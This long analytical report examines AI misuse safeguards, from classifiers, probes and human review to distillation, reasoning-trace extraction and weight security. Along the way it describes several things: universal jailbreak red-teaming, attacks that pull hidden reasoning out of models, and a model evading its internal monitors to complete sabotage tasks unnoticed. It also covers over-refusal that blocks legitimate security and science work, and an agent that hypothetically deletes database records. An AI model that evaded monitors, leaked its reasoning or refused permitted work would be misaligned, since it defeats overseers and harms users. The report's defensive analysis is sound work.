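A lot depends on these safeguards. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and expected it to defeat every model released in 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, running without the public version's guardrails against cyberattacks, broke through in all 12 attempts. The median attempt cost $168. The result is a little less impressive because a set-up error gave the model more access to internal systems than AISI intended, as Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

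When GPT-6.2 went on general sale, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* concluded that banks must now assume attackers have the same tools as their defenders. It is sensible for banks to plan on that basis, but attackers have the same tools only to the extent that the safeguards fail. Published scores can also overstate what ordinary customers get. For example, OpenAI didn't use the default set-up when it measured GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills.

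### From a request to a suspension

Suppose a customer who says he works for a hospital pastes in part of its login program and asks for working code that uses any flaw in it to break in. A provider with a full set of safeguards has several chances to stop him.

The model itself may refuse requests after refusal training, which is further training on requests it should decline, mixed with similar ones it should answer. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that, at launch, Astra would help ordinary customers review code for security but would not write exploits. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in one of OpenAI's cyber tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

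The remaining 8.5% matters if a customer can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that refuses a request once will often refuse it again, while a person can learn from each refusal.

A classifier may catch a request that the model would have answered, because wording that misleads the model won't necessarily mislead a separate program. Another classifier can check the answer as the model writes it and cut it off. This helps when the request looks innocent but the answer contains an exploit.

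The provider can also look at the account's history. A customer who has spent three weeks repairing the same login program is probably telling the truth, while one who asked about five unrelated hospitals this morning may not be. If the history is worrying but not conclusive, the provider can make the model more cautious with that customer, as OpenAI does with users it flags as potentially high risk.

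A human reviewer might then read the conversations, ask the customer for proof that he works for the hospital, and suspend the account if he has none. Suspension is the strongest measure a provider can take by itself, but the customer keeps any code he has already received and may be able to open another account.

### What classifiers can block

The best public evidence about classifiers comes from Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a subject. These are especially worrying because a novice who wants to make a chemical weapon needs help with many steps and can't tell when an answer is wrong, so a jailbreak that works on one question in ten would be of little use to him.

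The researchers began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifiers should block and allow. For example, explaining high-school chemistry is allowed, but explaining how to purify a restricted chemical is not. A model without refusal training then wrote example questions and answers for both allowed and blocked content. The researchers translated and paraphrased these examples, added known jailbreaks to them, and trained the classifiers on the results. If a new danger appears, the developer can add it to the constitution and generate new examples.

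One classifier checks the request, and another checks the answer as it is generated. After every token, the second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate goes above a threshold, the system stops the answer. A lower threshold catches more harmful answers but also interrupts more harmless ones.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype protected by a classifier, and offered them up to $15,000 for getting it to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody had got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One person seemed to have succeeded, but this was because of a fault in the surrounding software, which briefly kept sending text after the classifier had flagged it. Even a good classifier therefore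 needs software that stops the output as soon as it is flagged.

The prototype also refused many more requests than later versions did, so the team built an improved version and tested it automatically on jailbreaks it hadn't seen in training. The model refused over 95% of these jailbreaks with the classifiers and 14% without them. The classifiers raised the share of real customer requests that the model refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run it by 23.7%.

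These figures look good, but they come from two different systems. The system that withstood thousands of hours of human attack refused too many requests. The practical version had undergone only automated tests, which are easier to pass because a program repeats or varies known tricks, while a determined person may invent new ones.

### The cheaper version

Human testers found weaknesses in the 2025 design. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain that some attacks produced answers that looked harmless without the question. A classifier that checks only the answer will miss these, so the researchers replaced the original pair of classifiers with one that judges the question and answer together.

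The new classifier was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run than the old pair. The team reduced the cost by using it only on what a first check flagged. The first check can be oversensitive because a false alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

In the final system, the first check is a linear probe. As a model processes each token, it produces a long list of internal numbers, and the probe multiplies each by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A high total means the exchange resembles harmful ones. The model has already calculated the internal numbers, so the probe adds almost no computation. For a medium-sized model, the researchers estimate that the probe would need about 1/20,000 as much computation as even a small separate classifier.

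Probes tend to flag harmless text, because instructions for a sauce and for a poison may both begin with heating a liquid. The researchers averaged the score over 16 tokens during training so that one alarming word wouldn't trigger the probe. They also adjusted the training so that the probe could score a harmless opening as harmless even when the rest of the answer was harmful.

The probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to the full classifier, and the system combines the two scores:

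final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Combining the two checks works better than using either alone because they tend to make different mistakes. Adding a second ordinary classifier to the first helps less because their mistakes are more similar.

The researchers compared four systems by asking people to try to make them answer eight forbidden questions. They counted it as a serious failure when a single attack got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

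| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious failures per 100,000 attempts | Share of real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer judged together | 150 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is the clearest improvement. If the 2025 design added 23.7% to the cost of running a model, the final system would add a little under 1%. This is a rough estimate because the two papers tested different set-ups. A company that spends $10 billion a year running its models would pay less than $100 million extra a year, instead of about $2.4 billion.

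The improvement in security is less certain. Testers found one serious failure in the final system after about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. At the failure rate of the 2025 design, they would have been expected to find three or four, but would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The researchers also report that experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, using substantial effort and automated tools. When testers find no universal jailbreak, it may be because none of them was skilled enough.

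Refusals have fallen less than they appear to in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison. They compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but when they measured the 2025 design themselves, it refused only 0.073% of real requests.

Even an imperfect classifier makes attacks harder. Successful attacks often require such awkward phrasing that the model gives worse answers. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally but 49% and 32.3% under two of the attacks. Attackers also have to make many attempts, which gives the provider a chance to notice them. The one serious failure of the final system took 30 hours to find, which would be about 3,400 attempts at the testers' average pace. A provider that reviews account histories should notice a customer who spends that long asking about chemical weapons.

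### The false-alarm problem

Classifiers can block a request automatically, but suspending someone's account based only on a classifier's output would be harsh. Having people decide on suspensions is difficult because there are so many users.

Suppose a service has 1.2 billion weekly users, and one in a million of them intends serious harm. The provider's detector reviews each user's activity weekly, catching 95% of the dangerous users and wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. A second filter then passes on 95% of the dangerous users who were flagged and 1% of the false alarms.

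| | Dangerous users | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Use the service | 1,200 | about 1.2 billion |
| Set off the detector | 1,140 | about 1.2 million |
| Get past the second filter to a reviewer | 1,083 | about 12,000 |

Without the second filter, only about one flagged user in a thousand is dangerous. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each flagged user, the work takes 100,000 hours a week, enough to occupy about 2,500 full-time staff. Most reviewers would go days without seeing a real case, and they would probably start approving everything out of habit.

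With the second filter, 27 reviewers are enough, and about one in twelve of the cases they review is real. But the filter wrongly clears 57 dangerous users, in addition to the 60 the detector missed. The provider still finds about 90% of the dangerous users.

The number of reviewers depends almost entirely on the number of false alarms. Even if only one user in ten million were dangerous, the provider would need about 2,500 reviewers without the second filter. A provider with too much to review should therefore reduce false alarms before trying to catch the last few dangerous users.

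The second filter can correct the first one's mistakes only if it uses different information. If both flag requests for containing the word "exploit", the second will repeat nearly all of them. The second might check whether the customer owns the program he is asking about, or whether he has asked about several targets.

The example also understates false alarms because it assumes the detector judges each user only once a week. Suppose it judged every request separately, with the same 0.1% error rate, and each user made 50 requests a week. If the errors were independent, nearly 5% of honest users, about 58 million people, would set off at least one false alarm each week. Providers can let a classifier refuse individual requests at this scale, but they can't have a person review every refusal.

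A provider also doesn't know its true detection rate, because it can measure how many test attacks it catches but can't count the real ones it misses. Five minutes may also be far too short for a review. A reviewer who isn't a virologist may need an expert to judge whether a question about growing cells is routine, and there aren't many such experts to hire.

### What monitoring can't see

Someone can carry out a harmful project through individually harmless requests. Questions about how a hospital schedules its backups, how a remote login program works and how to write a convincing email to staff all have ordinary uses. A provider might notice the pattern if all the questions came from one account, but not if the customer took half of them to another company's model. Each provider would then have only part of the evidence, which might not be enough to suspend anyone.

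Ordinary teaching is a harder case because there may be nothing to detect. A student who asks why a program crashes when it reads a damaged photograph needs the answer to write safe software. She could also use it to write an exploit, and she may not have decided yet which to do. The same problem can arise when the student is software. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that a model trained on many harmless coding answers may pick up skills useful in attacks.

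The provider also cannot see what happens on the customer's own machine. It can see a model write a program that tests passwords, but not whether the customer runs the program on his own server or someone else's. No provider monitors open-weight models that people run at home, so monitoring can delay the spread of a skill only while the hosted model is better than the open-weight ones.

When the model works as an agent, the provider has to monitor the model as well as the customer. OpenAI checks all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions. Although some classifiers need little compute, OpenAI says these checks have a "significant compute cost".

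Such monitors can look for warning signs in the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before it acts, but this helps only if the model's intentions show there. When OpenAI told GPT-6.2 Astra to evade its internal monitors, the model could sometimes carry out certain sabotage tasks unnoticed. Astra is better at this in some tests, according to its system card, which Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. These tests show what the models can do when asked, and OpenAI's other tests found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security rules. But if a model can evade a monitor on request, the fact that the monitor found nothing is weak evidence that the model has done nothing wrong.

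### What honest users lose

Even at a refusal rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, wrongly refused requests are concentrated among certain users. A chemist might be refused every week, while someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and travel plans may never be. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than an ordinary classifier did. A provider that looks only at its average refusal rate could easily overlook that its product has become useless to toxicologists.

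In cybersecurity, refusals block more legitimate work because defenders and attackers make such similar requests. Hugging Face said such refusals had limited which AI tools it could use, according to Fortune.

GPT-6.2 shows how limits on requests can interfere more with legitimate work as models improve. In OpenAI's test on recent flaws in Google's browser, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of the attacker's choice in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Infobae reports that OpenAI responded with stricter default limits on high-risk requests. The company acknowledges that these limits hinder some legitimate research into software flaws, and says the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cybersecurity work.

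OpenAI adjusted what both GPT-6.2 models would refuse, partly because of their greater skill and partly because they were easier to jailbreak than GPT-6 Astra in early tests. Honest users therefore have harmless requests refused partly because of a weakness in the safeguards. If the models were better at resisting manipulation, OpenAI could limit refusals more closely to requests that are really dangerous.

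A security team that doesn't qualify for reduced refusals on GPT-6.2 may be better off with the older model, even though the new one costs developers 20% less. This is odd given that OpenAI wants defenders to have the best tools first, but it can loosen the limits later.

Safety and usefulness don't always conflict. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. This is plausible where the two kinds of request differ and the older model was bad at telling them apart. Better training helps much less when a penetration tester and a criminal send identical requests.

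### Privacy

Monitoring means that a company's software, and sometimes its staff, reads what customers write. People ask chatbots about illnesses, divorces and debts, and companies paste in contracts and details of unreleased products. In the example above, the second filter would cut the number of honest users whose conversations staff read from 1.2 million a week to 12,000. Reducing false alarms therefore protects privacy as well as saving money, although 12,000 a week still adds up to more than 600,000 a year.

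Stored conversations are also a security risk. When a hospital uses a model to look for flaws in its network, the conversation records the flaws the model finds, including those the hospital hasn't repaired yet. If the provider keeps these records for all its customers, a thief who gets into the archive may be able to use them to break into the hospital's network without needing an AI system to find the flaws.

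Some business customers therefore want zero data retention, meaning the provider doesn't keep their requests or its answers. A ConductAtlas (2026) record of changes to OpenAI's documents lists a piece titled "Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models". Classifiers can still block a request as it arrives, but a provider that deletes everything afterwards can't review an account's history, so it can't connect today's question with last week's or investigate when a victim reports an attack.

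As a compromise, a provider could keep only the exchanges that set off a classifier and delete the rest within minutes. But it would lose the harmless-looking parts of a project, which a reviewer often needs to understand the suspicious part. It could keep even less, such as a count of how often each account had set off a classifier for hacking or biology. A reviewer could use the count to find someone who makes hundreds of blocked requests, but not to tell whether that person is a criminal or a virologist.

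Reviewers could also read conversations without seeing the customer's name, and request the name only if they found something serious. This is cheap and worth doing, but it protects privacy less than it seems to, because people often identify themselves in what they write.

Protecting customers' privacy can make the classifiers less accurate. Sharma and colleagues paid outside contractors to provide examples of harmless requests instead of using customers' conversations. According to the 2026 paper, training data closer to real traffic might produce better classifiers. A provider could ask customers for permission to use their conversations, but the customers most likely to trigger false alarms, such as hospital security teams and vaccine laboratories, also have the best reasons to refuse.

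The provider could let these customers keep their own records and hand over the relevant part if an alarm goes off. The hospital's list of unrepaired flaws would then stay inside the hospital. This would suit organisations that the provider has already vetted, but not an anonymous customer, who could delete the records as soon as the provider asked for them.

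## Stopping other models from learning the skill from outputs

Refusals and monitoring mostly target requests that are dangerous in themselves. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, can get around them with harmless requests. For example, a rival company might train its own model on a hosted model's fixes for 100,000 ordinary bugs. The new model could become better at writing exploits even if none of the fixes contained one.

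### Why answers are also training data

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text, and in distillation the text is something the teacher wrote. The student's training tries to make the following quantity small, as set out in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026):

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(next token | all the tokens before it).

*N* is the number of tokens to predict, and *p* is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher actually wrote. A token the student gave a 50% chance adds 0.69 to the sum, while one it gave a 90% chance adds only 0.11. Over millions of tokens, the student learns to write what the teacher would have written. The calculation requires only the text, which the provider can't withhold from a customer who has paid for it.

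Developers can use a teacher model for more than imitation. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes how the teacher can also invent practice problems, remove errors from training data, or grade the student's attempts. Grading is valuable where good work is hard to recognise. A simple program can check a sum, but judging whether someone has moved a large piece of software to another programming language without breaking it takes a capable model.

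The student doesn't inherit the teacher's safeguards. The provider's classifiers and account checks run on its own computers, so they aren't copied to the student. A student trained on the teacher's refusals will learn to refuse, but a developer who wants a skill will ask questions the teacher answers and delete any refusals from the data. When AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, it helped with exploits and simulated attacks "without pushback", according to The Decoder. A distilled model would probably behave this way, but so would any model whose developer had never taught it to refuse.

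### OpenAI's experiment

On 20 November 2026 OpenAI published a study of how attack skills pass from a teacher model to a student model. The teacher, a model of GPT-6 Astra's class, worked on programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI then trained two copies of the same pretrained student on records of this work. One copy's records contained what customers normally see: the teacher's final answers, tool use, and reasoning summaries. The other's contained the teacher's exact step-by-step reasoning, which OpenAI hides from customers.

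Training had two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the students learned to imitate the teacher's records. In a light round of reinforcement learning, they attempted problems themselves and received rewards for correct solutions. OpenAI tested them after each stage on ExploitBench and on a second cyber test, SEC-bench Pro. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), gives the scores when the students could use the most reasoning, about 520,000 tokens:

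| Test | Stage | Student with summaries | Student with exact reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | After fine-tuning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After fine-tuning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | 30.6% | 38.4% |

The student with the exact reasoning did better on both tests at both stages. OpenAI concludes that protecting its models' reasoning can limit how much cyber skill they pass on, and that full traces of permitted work can teach skills that are useful well beyond that work.

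However, the student with summaries also did well. After reinforcement learning, its score was 73% of the other student's on ExploitBench and 80% on SEC-bench Pro, so hiding the reasoning perfectly would have lowered the student's final scores in this experiment by about a quarter and a fifth. A provider can't hide the rest of the output, because that is the product.

It is harder to say how much of either student's skill came from the teacher. The pretrained student may already have had some knowledge of exploits, and reinforcement learning clearly added a lot, since it raised the SEC-bench Pro score of the student with summaries from 1.5% to 30.6%. Separating these effects would require a third student that went through the same reinforcement learning without training on the teacher's work. The study is good evidence that hidden reasoning from harmless tasks helps a student with attacks,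 but weaker evidence about how much the visible answers help.

The advantage of exact reasoning also disappeared when the students were limited to about 16,000 tokens. After reinforcement learning, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench and the student trained on exact reasoning scored 13.6%. Perhaps the second student had learned to reason at length and ran out of tokens before it finished. This doesn't help defenders much, because 520,000 tokens would cost only about $21 even at the $40 per million that OpenAI charges for GPT-6.2 Astra's output, and an attacker running his own copy of a student model would probably pay less.

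### The campaigns of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) is the most detailed public account of distillation by rivals. Anthropic said three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically sensitive questions |
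| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of tools and computers |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools |

The companies wanted the skills that customers pay for, which is why OpenAI's experiment on harmless coding work matters. Exploits and pathogens are not on the list. Anthropic caught MiniMax before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that version within 24 hours.

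Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimates that the three campaigns yielded 150 to 400 billion tokens. DeepSeek made only about 1% of the exchanges. If all exchanges were about equally long, it got 1.4 to 3.6 billion tokens, less than the 6.4 billion it is thought to have used to fine-tune its R1 model. MiniMax would have got at least 118 billion. CNAS is therefore misleading about DeepSeek when it says that the total, even divided among the three companies, would be larger than the R1 figure "by orders of magnitude".

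*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic accused Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models, running from 22 April to 5 June. In September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA jointly warned that six Chinese companies had been distilling American models illicitly for almost two years, according to Punto Informatico's *Distillazione non autorizzata*.

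China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the allegations on 9 September. It said they had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The ministry is right about the technique, since American companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and some sell tools that let customers do the same. But this doesn't address the American complaint, which is about false accounts, broken contracts and evaded regional bans.

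OpenAI described a smaller campaign on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The operators manipulated its models into revealing their hidden reasoning, without breaking any encryption or getting into a database. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, the activity began on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, when over 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests, and OpenAI had stopped it by 28 July. OpenAI traced the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but wasn't sure that a single group was behind all of it.

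OpenAI didn't say how many of the 16,000 requests succeeded, which models they targeted, or how many of the users had links to Moonshot. Moonshot had denied in July that it made Kimi K3 by distillation. Outsiders can't check either company's claims because they don't have OpenAI's account records or Moonshot's training data.

### Hiding the reasoning

OpenAI and Anthropic now protect reasoning traces much as they protect other secrets. Xint, a security firm, explains that traces are valuable because they record abandoned approaches and corrections, so a model trained on them can learn both the right answer and how to recover from mistakes.

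A model's reasoning can leak even when the provider keeps it off the screen. In a long conversation, the model needs its earlier reasoning to continue the work, so the provider sends an encrypted copy to the customer's computer, which returns it with the next request. In August, a group of academic and industry researchers showed that they could recover readable reasoning from such copies at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The companies blocked that method, but Xint found another at OpenAI, which fixed the flaw on 23 October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*.

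OpenAI trained GPT-6.2 to recognise and refuse attempts to extract its reasoning, while still explaining its answers when someone has an ordinary reason to ask. Classifiers check the customer's request and the model's reply, including anything the model sends to other software. The system also ties hidden reasoning to the conversation that produced it, so if someone rewrites an earlier message, the system discards the reasoning that came after it.

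According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, OpenAI tested these defences with six attacker models that adapted their tactics to what they saw. Attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

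If each request in the July campaign had been one such attack, 16,000 requests would have yielded about 8,600 traces at the old rate and 32 at the new one. But OpenAI ran this test itself, and the test compares two models as well as two sets of safeguards. The attackers were also programs working from methods OpenAI's testers already knew. The flaw that Xint found, which OpenAI's August fixes didn't cover, shows that a new method can get past defences that stop known attacks.

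Anthropic said on 12 October that new classifiers had cut the amount of reasoning extracted on its platform by 90–99%.

### Finding the accounts

A single account in a distillation campaign can look ordinary. The accounts in Anthropic's February report averaged about 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Many honest customers write prompts like Anthropic's example, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning. Such a prompt becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

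Providers therefore look for connections between accounts. CNAS sorts the clues into four kinds: what customers ask for, who they claim to be, where their requests come from, and how they behave over time. Two hundred accounts that share a payment method and all switch to a new model on the day of its release probably belong together.

OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. Anthropic says it has banned tens of thousands, often within two hours of a campaign starting, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Bans work only if new accounts are hard to get. In one case, a reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each one as Anthropic closed it.

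Identity checks make replacement accounts more expensive. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because fraudsters used these most often. Since 20 November, OpenAI has also required businesses to get its approval before reselling direct access to its models. A company that only builds a model into its own app doesn't need approval. These checks shift some of the work from the provider to students, researchers and small firms, who have little time for paperwork.

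A provider also can't see every use of its own model. For example, customers can use Claude through Amazon's cloud, and Amazon promises not to share their requests or the answers with the model's developer. This keeps a hospital's questions confidential, but it also hides whatever part of a campaign runs through Amazon.

Companies can partly counter distillation by warning each other about it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have agreed to share information on distillation attempts, according to Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*. OpenAI also shared its findings on the July campaign with the government and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Legal and privacy rules limit how much the companies can share while a campaign is still running.

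Cooperation between providers matters because a distiller blocked by one can go to another. IBTimes UK cites a report in The Information that Anthropic's tighter defences pushed DeepSeek and Moonshot towards OpenAI, and that both relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's outputs to train their latest models. One of these was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released on 4 November, two months after Astra went on sale. The report rests largely on unnamed sources, and nobody has published records that confirm it. But it is plausible, since in OpenAI's own tests Astra originally revealed its reasoning in about half of attacks.

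These detection methods all depend on volume. A criminal group that only wants to make an open-weight model better at hacking might be content with a few thousand good answers, collected over several months under one name, and the provider would have no pattern to find. The group would gain much less than MiniMax could from 13 million, because, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, a student model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs its developer obtains.

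### Altering the answers

If a provider can't keep its outputs away from a student model, it can try to make them less useful for training. The best-known technique is antidistillation sampling. A model usually has several reasonable choices for its next token, and this method favours those that will help a student least, while trying to keep the final answer correct.

The method can make the text harder for people to read too. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* shows an altered solution to a school maths problem in which the model mixes languages and leaves broken fragments in its reasoning. The answer is still right, so a test that checks only answers would miss the damage. The paper proposes a variant meant to keep the reasoning readable.

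A company distilling a model might notice something odd about its outputs and rewrite them before training. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) tested this by altering the style of a model's reasoning and then running the result through a program that replaces words and reorders sentences. Student models trained on the rewritten text still did worse than they would have with clean text. This is encouraging, but the paper calls that kind of program a "legacy" attack, and an AI company would more likely have a capable language model do the rewriting.

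A distiller could instead keep the good examples and ignore the rest. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tests defences against a "strategic student", which gives each piece of reasoning a weight before learning from it. In the examples shown, the student gave clean reasoning more weight than faulty reasoning. A defence that inserts mistakes could therefore fail against this kind of student, even if it looks strong against one that learns from everything.

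The same paper examines a defence called PoE that avoids obvious mistakes. The ordinary teacher's reasoning tends to include false starts and repeated checks, while PoE's is shorter and more polished. In one problem, the ordinary teacher works out a general formula for a function before using it, while PoE substitutes two numbers to get the required value directly. A strategic student has no errors to filter out here, but it also has less working to learn from. For a customer who only wants the solution, the shorter version may even be better.

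These experiments assume that the model shows its full reasoning. OpenAI shows only summaries, so for it, altering the reasoning would mainly be a backup in case some of it leaked. It would be more useful to a company that wants to let customers read the reasoning. Altering the final answers is much less attractive, because customers wouldn't want to pay for a bug fix that was deliberately made hard to learn from.

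The American agencies recommend changing the answers only when a provider suspects malicious distillation. This spares most customers, but it could be unfair to those who are wrongly suspected. They could complain if they lost an account, but they may never find out that their answers were made subtly worse, and they may use those answers in software that other people depend on.

### How much distillation explains

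Anthropic says that the apparently rapid progress of the accused companies depends "in significant part" on capabilities they took from American models. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was more cautious in testimony to a Senate committee on 22 April 2026 (Toner, 2026). She saw strong evidence that Chinese companies use distillation and thought it gave them at least some benefit, but she considered it unlikely to be the main reason they keep up with American companies.

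She argues that distillation can supply training data and let a developer shorten or skip parts of the work, but can't reproduce a whole model. The student's developer still needs a pretrained model, chips, and people who know how to use them. Chinese researchers have made advances of their own, and companies also gain from hiring staff and from stolen secrets. In 2023, for example, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how the company develops its technology.

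CNAS considers distillation more important, partly because it would be "a remarkable strategic error" for firms in such a competitive market to spend so much on something that didn't work. It also cites Chinese engineers who describe the practice as common. This evidence shows that the companies expect a benefit, but not how large the benefit is. CNAS acknowledges that measuring it properly would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

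Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming, which may be the easiest skills to distil but are also the ones a company short of chips would work on first. The researchers who recovered hidden reasoning in August also gave several open-weight models 90 questions. When they supplied the opening words of a closed model's reasoning, Kimi K3 continued it in a strikingly similar way, while a DeepSeek model and one from the American company Thinking Machines did not resemble the Claude model tested. But the researchers wrote that their work "cannot causally establish distillation", according to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?*.

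Toner's view seems better supported, but even if distillation isn't the main cause of a skill's spread, a developer that wants to delay the spread needs to know how much longer the skill would stay rare without distillation. Suppose open-weight models are five months behind, and would be seven months behind if nobody could distil. Perfect defences would then give software makers two more months to repair flaws, which would be worth having. The defences wouldn't keep the skill rare for years, because rivals could still develop it themselves.

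### What honest customers lose

Hidden reasoning makes an AI agent harder to supervise. Suppose a company tells an agent to tidy a database, and the agent decides to delete records it doesn't recognise. Someone reading its full reasoning might stop it, but a summary might omit that decision. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to find out why an agent went wrong. He concedes that a model's reasoning doesn't always reliably predict its behaviour, but says it is often the first sign of trouble.

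This objection is strong when it comes from a business that runs agents unsupervised for hours, and it concerns safety as well as convenience. A provider could let vetted customers read full traces under the kind of agreement it already uses for restricted cyber models, but it would have to trust them not to pass the traces on.

Developers also have to change their software. Many shorten a long conversation by replacing old messages with a summary. With GPT-6.2, this makes the system discard the reasoning that came after those messages, so the model has to redo it, which takes longer, costs more, and can make the answer worse. OpenAI's own tool for shortening conversations keeps the later reasoning, but a company with a working product has to rebuild part of that product to use the tool.

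Anthropic says it wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests and charges for blocked requests. At a service with 100 million requests a day, 0.1% would be 100,000 a day. OpenAI's post gives no such figure, according to 日本時事新聞, so nobody outside the company can weigh the fall from 54.0% to 0.2% against its effect on customers. That effect matters because a model that refused to explain anything would also score well on that test.

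Wrongful bans are more serious than blocked requests, because a small company can lose the service its product runs on. Toner warned the Senate that many ways of clamping down on distillation would probably also flag legitimate activity. A university group that sends a model 50,000 similar questions for a study looks a lot like a distiller. It may be one, since academics often distil commercial models for research, which most people accept if the academics don't compete with the provider.

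OpenAI's new usage rules, also in force since 20 November, widen the risk. They forbid customers from using OpenAI's models to write training data, set tasks, grade answers or select data for a model meant to replace OpenAI's, even if the customer does this for another company and trains nothing herself. A freelancer who uses ChatGPT to check exam questions may break the rules without knowing that her client is building a rival chatbot.

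### What the US government has done

On 23 April 2026 the White House science office issued memorandum NSTM-4. In it, Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused foreign groups of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models, ASIS International reports. The memorandum also outlined how the government would help companies defend themselves and hold the groups accountable.

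At the same time, Congress was considering the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026 (H.R. 8283), which would direct the government to identify, punish and deter this kind of distillation. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously on 22 April, but it still needed to pass the full House and the Senate. In its 20 November post, OpenAI was still calling for legislation to let the government identify and sanction foreign distillers, which suggests that Congress had not yet enacted such a law.

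The government may be able to act against distillation without a new law. Just Security published a proposal to use existing legal powers in stages, and officials have already threatened sanctions on Chinese companies, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters in July that technology could also address the problem.

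Sanctions and technical defences work best against different people. Moonshot sells its models under its own name and has foreign customers to lose, so a credible threat of sanctions might change its behaviour even if it could still get past the classifiers. The same threat would do little to deter someone who trains a private hacking model under a false name. Sanctions also require the government to show who was behind the accounts, and so far most of the evidence has come from competitors of the accused.

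## Guarding or publishing the weights

Anyone who gets a model's weights has the model itself, rather than the imitation a rival gets by distilling it. They can run it without the provider's classifiers, access tiers or suspensions, and can train away its refusals. Filtering the training data is the only safeguard that remains in the copy, and it can take little effort to undo.

Access tiers are especially vulnerable to theft because several tiers can share one set of weights, as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 do. Someone who stole the public product's weights would also have the restricted product's.

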